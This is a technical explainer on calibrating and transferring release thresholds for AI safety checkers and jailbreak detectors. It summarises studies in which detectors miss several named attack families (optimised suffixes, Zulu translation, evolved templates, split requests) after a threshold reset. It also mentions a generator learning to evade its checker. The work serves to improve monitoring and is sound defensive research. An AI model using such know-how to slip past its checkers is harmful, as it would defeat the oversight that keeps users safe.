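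All these methods treat human labels as correct. If people wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless level 2 drafts as harmful, an audit of 1,000 would find about ten apparent misses instead of five. A second person can check every draft marked as harmful with little extra work, because there are few of them. Checking for harm that the first reader overlooked takes more work, because it requires rereading some of the drafts marked as harmless.

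### How good must a grader be?

An operator can require a judge to pass a test before trusting its labels. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), which proposes a system of safeguards and release checks for AI models, required the judges' scores to have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.50 with the reference scores and an average error of at most 0.30 on a normalised scale. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores rank items. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 39 held-out examples from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of responses to harmful requests. The median of their scores passed, with a correlation of 0.578 and an error of 0.176.

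These requirements are too weak for setting a release threshold. With 39 examples, a correlation of 0.578 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.31 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be well below the requirement. Rank correlation also ignores how strictly a judge scores, so a judge could pass and still be too lenient for the threshold.

The error limit is loose too. If the limit is a share of the scale's range, 0.30 equals 1.2 levels on a scale of 1 to 5. A judge that gave every draft a 3 would meet that limit if the true levels were evenly spread. The observed error of 0.176 would be about 0.7 of a level, enough to move many drafts across a threshold.

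Eslamimehr used the judges to compare models' average behaviour, which is less demanding than deciding whether to release each draft. Even for that purpose, the test did not match how the judges were later used. The test combined three judges, but the main study assigned two to each response. Only 449 of the 1,588 attempted judgments succeeded, and these covered 375 responses, so most of those responses had a single judgment. No human checked the results. For a follow-up study, Eslamimehr proposes that experts review serious positives, disagreements between judges and a stratified sample of negatives.

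A better requirement for a checker would be upper confidence bounds on its miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold t, estimated from the service's drafts and reported separately for each serious type of harm. A judge that only grades audits doesn't need to meet the same standard if human labels correct its estimates.

### Writing down the justification

A written justification lets people check the reasoning behind a threshold they did not choose. The table shows what one might contain for the invented service at t=2, using the earlier 400-draft sample.

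| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and unit | The policy's definition of harm, applied to each final response after any redrafts |
| Costs or caps | A released harm is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals; t=2 is cheapest for any ratio from 9.9 to 198 |
| Data | 400 harmful drafts, with their dates, sources and labelling rules, none used to tune the checker |
| Bounds | 20 misses, so the miss rate is at most 7.2% with 95% confidence |
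| Assumptions | Prevalence near 1%, independent drafts, and no change of generator, judge or rubric |
| Known gaps | Types of harm with too few examples to certify, and harmful drafts at level 1 |
| Owner | A named person with the authority to lower t or stop releases |
| Triggers for review | A new model or rubric, a serious incident, a poor audit result or a fixed expiry date |

Gao's study used a similar record with eight fields: what the monitor predicts, when it makes the prediction, what information a competing method may use, how to group related cases, what unit an alarm applies to, the method of comparison, the calibration data and the costs. The unit also matters for release thresholds when a request can produce several drafts.

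A trigger should be specific enough that nobody has to argue about whether it has been met. Suppose people audit 1,000 level 2 drafts each week and expect to find five harmful ones. If finding 11 or more triggers a review, that would happen by chance in about 1% of weeks. If the harmful share doubled, the audit would trigger a review in only about 40% of weeks, so the operator should also watch the total over several weeks.

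Eslamimehr's design makes such a record part of the release process. A signed file lists the model version, the risk limits, unresolved problems, approvers and an expiry date. The system may run only while the signatures are valid and every requirement is met. Any material change requires a new evaluation and new signatures. Eslamimehr specified these production controls but did not deploy them.

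Justifying a threshold is like writing a small part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspirational "north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

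*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in more detail. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. A senior leader is responsible for the case, auditors can check its evidence, and the company must have a plan to pause training if a new finding may invalidate the case.

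These rules cover training, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes safeguards for internal use and public release. A release threshold belongs to the public release stage, and its justification would be one piece of evidence alongside tests of the generator, security and monitoring. An operator of a smaller service could still adopt the practice of the dissenting report by asking a colleague to look for flaws in the justification.

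## Whether a threshold transfers to another deployment

An operator who launches a second product or updates a model may want to keep the old threshold. Whether it still works depends on what has changed. Harm may become rarer or more common, harmless users may ask about new subjects, attackers may find new methods, or the operator may replace the generator or the checker. These changes affect different numbers and require different data to correct for.

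| What changes | What it affects | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The probability of harm at each level, and so any threshold based on costs | An estimate of the new prevalence |
| Harmless traffic | The false-alarm rate | Recent harmless drafts |
| Kinds of harm | The miss rate | Labelled examples of the new harm |
| The checker | Both error rates | Stored labelled drafts, scored again |
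| The generator | Possibly all of these | New drafts with new labels |

### When harm becomes rarer or more common

The cheapest threshold depends on prevalence, even if the checker scores harmful and harmless drafts exactly as before. In the invented example, level 3 holds 15% of harmful drafts and 1.5% of harmless ones, so a score of 3 multiplies the odds of harm by ten, whatever they were to begin with. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the correction for a new prevalence is

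new odds at a level = old odds at that level × (new overall odds / old overall odds).

Suppose harmful drafts fall from 1% to 0.05% of traffic. The overall odds of harm fall from 1/99 to 1/1,999. At level 3, the odds fall from 0.101 to 0.005, so the probability of harm drops from 9.2% to 0.5%. If a released harm is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, the cut-off is 0.99%, so the operator should now release level 3 and move t from 2 to 3.

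| Level | Probability of harm at 0.05% prevalence | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 9.2% | 34% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 43% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 83% | 96% |
| Best t if H/R = 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Because the scale is so coarse, small changes in prevalence don't change which threshold is best. With this cost ratio, t=2 has the lowest cost at any prevalence from about 0.1% to 2%.

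The correction assumes what Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call label shift, meaning that the mix of harmful and harmless drafts changes but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. This is plausible in their medical example, where more people catch pneumonia in winter but the signs on an X-ray stay the same. It is less plausible if harm became rarer because a new generator stopped writing the most blatantly harmful drafts, since the remaining harmful drafts would be subtler. If the 50 harmful drafts left each day were spread 5, 10, 20, 10 and 5 across the five levels, the true probability of harm at level 3 would be 1.3%, and t=2 would still be the best threshold.

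If the inputs in the new deployment look different, correcting for prevalence may not help, even when the exact prevalence is known. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tested classifiers of mass-shooting risk on records from a new source and corrected their probabilities using the true share of each risk class there. The classifiers still found none of the highest-risk cases, because their scores on the new records no longer separated those cases from the rest.

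Errors in the original calibration also remain after the correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size when prevalence changes. If the operator had overestimated the odds at level 3 by a factor of two, the corrected probability would be about 1.0%, almost exactly at the cut-off, instead of 0.5%.

Loosening a threshold is a poor bet when the evidence that prevalence has fallen is weak. If prevalence has fallen to 0.05%, moving from t=2 to t=3 cuts the daily cost from about 2,250 to 1,500. If it is still 1%, the same move raises the cost from 6,980 to 20,495. The operator would need to be about 95% sure of the fall for the move to lower the expected cost.

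The correction can also hide where the extra releases come from. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that predicted a later clinical event in lung-cancer patients and either cleared each patient or sent them to human review. After a prevalence correction, the system sent fewer patients to review, but some of those it cleared went on to have the event. Its guarantee limited errors to 10% of all patients. Because only 22.8% of patients had the event, the system could have missed up to 44% of those patients without exceeding the limit.

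The researchers used separate groups of labelled patients to correct for prevalence, set the threshold and test the result, which uses up scarce labels. With 400 harmful drafts, the invented service's pipeline can miss up to 12 (3%) and still support a claim that it misses no more than 5%. With a third of those drafts, it could miss only two (1.5%).

### Estimating the new prevalence

Under label shift, an operator can estimate prevalence without labelling any of the new traffic. For a checker with a fixed threshold, the method of Lipton and colleagues is equivalent to applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the share of drafts withheld instead of to a grader's labels. When harm is rare, it is just as sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the invented checker withholds 2.05% of drafts at t=2, nearly all of them harmless. If its false-alarm rate had risen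 unnoticed from 2% to 2.1%, the estimated prevalence would be 0.16%, three times the true figure. Counting only level 5 drafts gives a more stable estimate, because a fifth of those drafts are harmful. The same relative rise in false alarms would increase that estimate only to 0.06%.

Other methods use the checker's probabilities instead of counting its decisions. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) found that an older maximum-likelihood method works very well if the operator calibrates the probabilities first. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), this kind of prevalence estimate became less accurate as calibration worsened, but it stayed much closer to the true prevalence than making no correction.

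### When harmless users write differently

A cap on false alarms depends on what harmless users write, but not on prevalence. In November 2026, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AUROC* with four detectors that look for jailbreak prompts in a language model's internal signals. They ran each detector on four open-weight models and set its threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied the threshold to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

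One detector, MTK, compares a model's internal representations of a prompt with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. Its false-alarm rate on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could push the rate up to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. One exception was the detector HiddenDetect on Mistral, which had a false-alarm rate of 2.6%.

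The gap for MTK arose because its curated prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, not because the calibration set was small. An equally small sample of ToxicChat gave a better threshold. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection from real users, though still imperfectly.

Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell. Averaged over 12 families of attack, it dropped from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The detector itself had not become worse. The earlier detection rates had depended on a threshold that flagged far more than 5% of real users' prompts. After the reset, MTK missed most attacks in several families that it ranked well:

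| Model | Attack | AUROC | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | SAA, which adds an optimised suffix | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 | Translation into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Mistral | DrAttack, which splits up the request | 0.928 | 12.4% |

These attacks score above most harmless prompts but below the threshold, which about 5% of harmless prompts exceed. A tiny change in the threshold can therefore greatly change how many attacks are detected. For SAA on Llama 2, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The same can happen on a five-level scale if nearly all the drafts from one attack are rated at the same level.

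The study measured how many attack prompts the detectors flagged, not how many harmful responses they prevented, and some of the flagged prompts would have failed anyway. It also used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker might evade them more often.

A threshold that produces no false alarms on calibration data can still produce many when task templates and source formats change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a threshold for a text-similarity check on AI agents that flagged none of 192 harmless replies. On new templates and formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from another (35.9%). If the new replies had resembled the old ones, zero flags in the first 192 would have implied a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%. The templates and formats changed together, so the study cannot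 separate their effects.

A change in traffic can also overwhelm human reviewers. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold so that its guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version without calibration training decided only 34% to 42%. A review team sized for a fifth of the cases would have received about three times that many.

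A transferred threshold can also be too lenient. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of production traffic. The lowest figure comes from the two-stage version, whose rate was bound to be lower because the researchers set only its second stage to 0.1%. If Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of production traffic, it could have used stricter thresholds and stopped more attacks. An operator moving a threshold from public data therefore cannot just add a safety margin for extra false alarms.

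### When new kinds of harm appear

A threshold can keep the same false-alarm rate while missing more harm over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The speed of this decline is approximate because they simulated the timing of some attacks based on the attacks' popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and real attackers who did might have made it fail sooner.

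Retraining the detector each week on its own labels for the latest prompts cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, without any new human labels. This works while new attacks resemble old ones, because the detector catches enough of each new variant to provide useful training labels. If an attack is wholly new, the detector labels it as harmless, and retraining on that label trains it to miss the attack.

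Piet and colleagues look for such attacks by separating a suspected jailbreak from the request inside it and combining the jailbreak with other, known harmful requests. If the model then gives harmful answers, the jailbreak works. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but caught some new types that the retrained detector missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could label the new attacks for the next calibration set.

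Adding examples of a new attack to a checker's reference prompts can make it worse at detecting others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with ones resembling SAA attacks and reset the threshold each time. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who updates a checker after an incident should test it on the old kinds of harm as well as the new one.

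Scores alone may not reveal a new kind of harm, just as they may not reveal that a generator has learned to evade its checker. If the invented service began producing 100 extra harmful drafts a day, all scoring 1 or 2, the miss rate at t=2 would rise from 5% to 14%, but the share of drafts withheld would stay at 2.9%.

### When the model or the checker changes

Updating a model also changes the inputs of any probe that reads its internal activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured the effect of leaving the probe and its threshold unchanged. The researchers trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set the thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones, and compared 18 cases before and after public model updates.

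The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any case, and a standard check based on AUROC flagged none of them. The updates had shifted and stretched the scores but did not change their order much.

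Eight of the ten increases came from turning a base model into an instruction-tuned one, which a running chat service has no reason to do. The study also included four updates from one released chat model to its successor, which are closer to what an operator would face. The false-alarm rate rose 2.3-fold in one, fell by about 94% in another and stayed within a factor of two in the other two. In the update with the 94% fall, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also dropped, from 74% to 37%. Four updates are too few to estimate how often such changes happen, but they show that the false-alarm rate can rise or fall.

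To reset the threshold, the researchers ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine cases they report for this method, the false-alarm rate returned to within a few per cent of its target, with no new labels. The detection rate did not always recover. After the largest rise, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. Anyone who can add harmful examples to the stored set can push the threshold up, so the operator has to control who can edit the set.

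The threshold also changes when the operator replaces the checker. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold among them, and one model's F1 fell by 28 points when it used another model's threshold. The models' overall scores did not predict the size or direction of the change in threshold.

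Operators who use another company's checker may not control when it changes. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies based on the service's category scores may need recalibration. Operators can notice such an upgrade by regularly scoring the same stored drafts, as they can with shifts between versions of a language-model judge.

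Stored drafts are less useful when the generator changes than when the checker does. A new checker can score the same drafts again, and their human labels remain correct because the text has not changed. The operator can also run the stored prompts through a new generator, but it will answer them differently, so people have to label the new drafts before the operator can calculate either error rate.

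### Detecting a change

Most shift detectors compare recent scores with a stored reference. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = the largest value of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. The detector raises an alarm when D passes a limit set on streams of ordinary traffic. In 800 trials, harmless prompts gave way abruptly to a stream made up mostly of harmful ones. The detector raised a valid alarm in 87% of trials, and with a window of 100 scores it took an average of 40 prompts to do so.

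Real changes are usually smaller. In a simulation where only some of the traffic changed, about 20% of it had to change before the detector raised an alarm in at least 80% of trials. CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, detected a change in only 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts. It adds up how far each score exceeds the usual average, minus a small allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.

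If prevalence in the invented service rose from 1% to 5%, the share of drafts above level 2 would rise from 2.9% to 6.7%. In a window of 100 drafts, that is about four more, which could happen by chance. Over a full day, the count would rise from 2,930 to 6,650, far too much to be chance. A busy service can therefore use daily counts to detect slow changes and a short window to detect sudden ones.

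The reference scores should come from the service's own traffic. In an experiment, mixing harmless prompts from ordinary conversations, coding and creative writing raised the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Using representative traffic to reset the detector's limit would be the obvious remedy, but CUSUM's results on mixed traffic were inconsistent.

An alarm also does not identify its cause. The rise to 6.7% could have occurred because harm became five times as common, or because the false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 5.8% while prevalence stayed the same. In the first case, an operator with a cost ratio of 100 should tighten the threshold to t=1. In the second, an operator with a cap on false alarms would have to loosen it. Labelling 50 withheld drafts would usually distinguish the two cases, since about 36 would be harmful in the first and about seven in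 the second.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that testing directly for a change in prevalence requires labels from before and after it. Suppose prevalence at the invented service was known to be 1%, and the service now labels 1,000 random drafts. It would find 16 or more harmful drafts about 5% of the time if prevalence had not changed, and about 84% of the time if it had doubled. If prevalence had started at 0.05%, the same test would need about 20,000 labels.

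### Recalibrating after launch

Resetting a threshold to meet a false-alarm cap requires drafts known to be harmless. Unlabelled traffic is a risky substitute because it can lead the operator to loosen the filter when harm becomes more common. Suppose the operator adjusts t so that the share of drafts withheld never exceeds its usual 2.9%. If prevalence rises to 5%, the operator would have to raise t from 2 to 4 to stay within that limit, and the miss rate would rise from 5% to 50%.

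The study of frozen probes found the same effect. The researchers reset thresholds by keeping the same rank in live traffic, while the harmful share of that traffic rose from 1% to 5%. The probes caught 20.5% to 32% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% when the researchers used stored harmless prompts instead. Resetting thresholds on unlabelled traffic is safer when harm is rare enough to be only a small part of what the checker flags, but the operator should still label a sample of flagged drafts to confirm that few are harmful.

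Software can also try to adapt automatically by giving more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. The online shift study tried this with four safety classifiers. For three of them, the model that estimated the weights separated old examples from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight. The weighting then had no effect, and the system gave no warning. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions fixed this for two of them on one type of change. The method is too unreliable to replace labels.

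Setting a new bound on the miss rate requires harmful drafts, and finding them can make recalibration laborious. At a prevalence of 0.05%, finding the 299 needed to certify a 1% miss rate would mean labelling about 600,000 random drafts, or six days of the invented service's output. Stored harmful drafts are a reasonable alternative after a change of checker, but they cannot be used to measure how often the checker misses a new kind of harm.

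Repeated recalibration also weakens the guarantee. If an operator certifies a new threshold every month with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 thresholds breaks the cap could be as high as 46%. To keep that chance below 5% for the whole year, the operator can allow only about a 0.4% chance of error each month. Certifying a 1% cap on misses would then take 546 harmful drafts each time instead of 299. Recalibrating only after a known change or an alarm can reduce the number of drafts needed over the year.

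### What carries over to a new service

An operator can usually reuse the procedure, which includes the labelling rules, the statistical test, the order in which thresholds are tested and the conditions that trigger a review. The relative weight given to harms and refusals can also carry over if both are about as serious in the new service as in the old one. The operator has to set the threshold again using new measurements of both error rates and the probability of harm at each score level.

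Suppose the invented service opens a second product for hospital staff, also with 100,000 drafts a day. Only 0.2% of drafts are harmful, and these score as they did before. Harmless drafts score higher because some discuss overdoses and injuries, with 70%, 20%, 7%, 2% and 1% of all harmless drafts at levels 1 to 5. At t=2, the false-alarm rate is 10% instead of 2%. With the same cost ratio of 100, t=3 has the lowest cost, at 6,994 a day compared with 10,980 for t=2.

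The operator may also need to change the ratio of the damage from releasing a harmful draft to the damage from refusing a legitimate question. If refusing a doctor's legitimate question did five times as much damage as refusing an ordinary user's, the ratio would fall to 20 and t=4 would do the least total damage. That setting would release half of all harmful drafts, so the operator should check how serious those drafts are before accepting it.

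The operator doesn't know any of these figures at launch. A cautious operator would start the hospital product at t=2, accept the extra refusals and label drafts from level 3. With a cost ratio of 100, releasing level 3 drafts makes sense if less than 0.99% of them are harmful. If a random sample of 1,000 contained four harmful drafts, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share would be about 0.9%, just low enough to justify moving to t=3.
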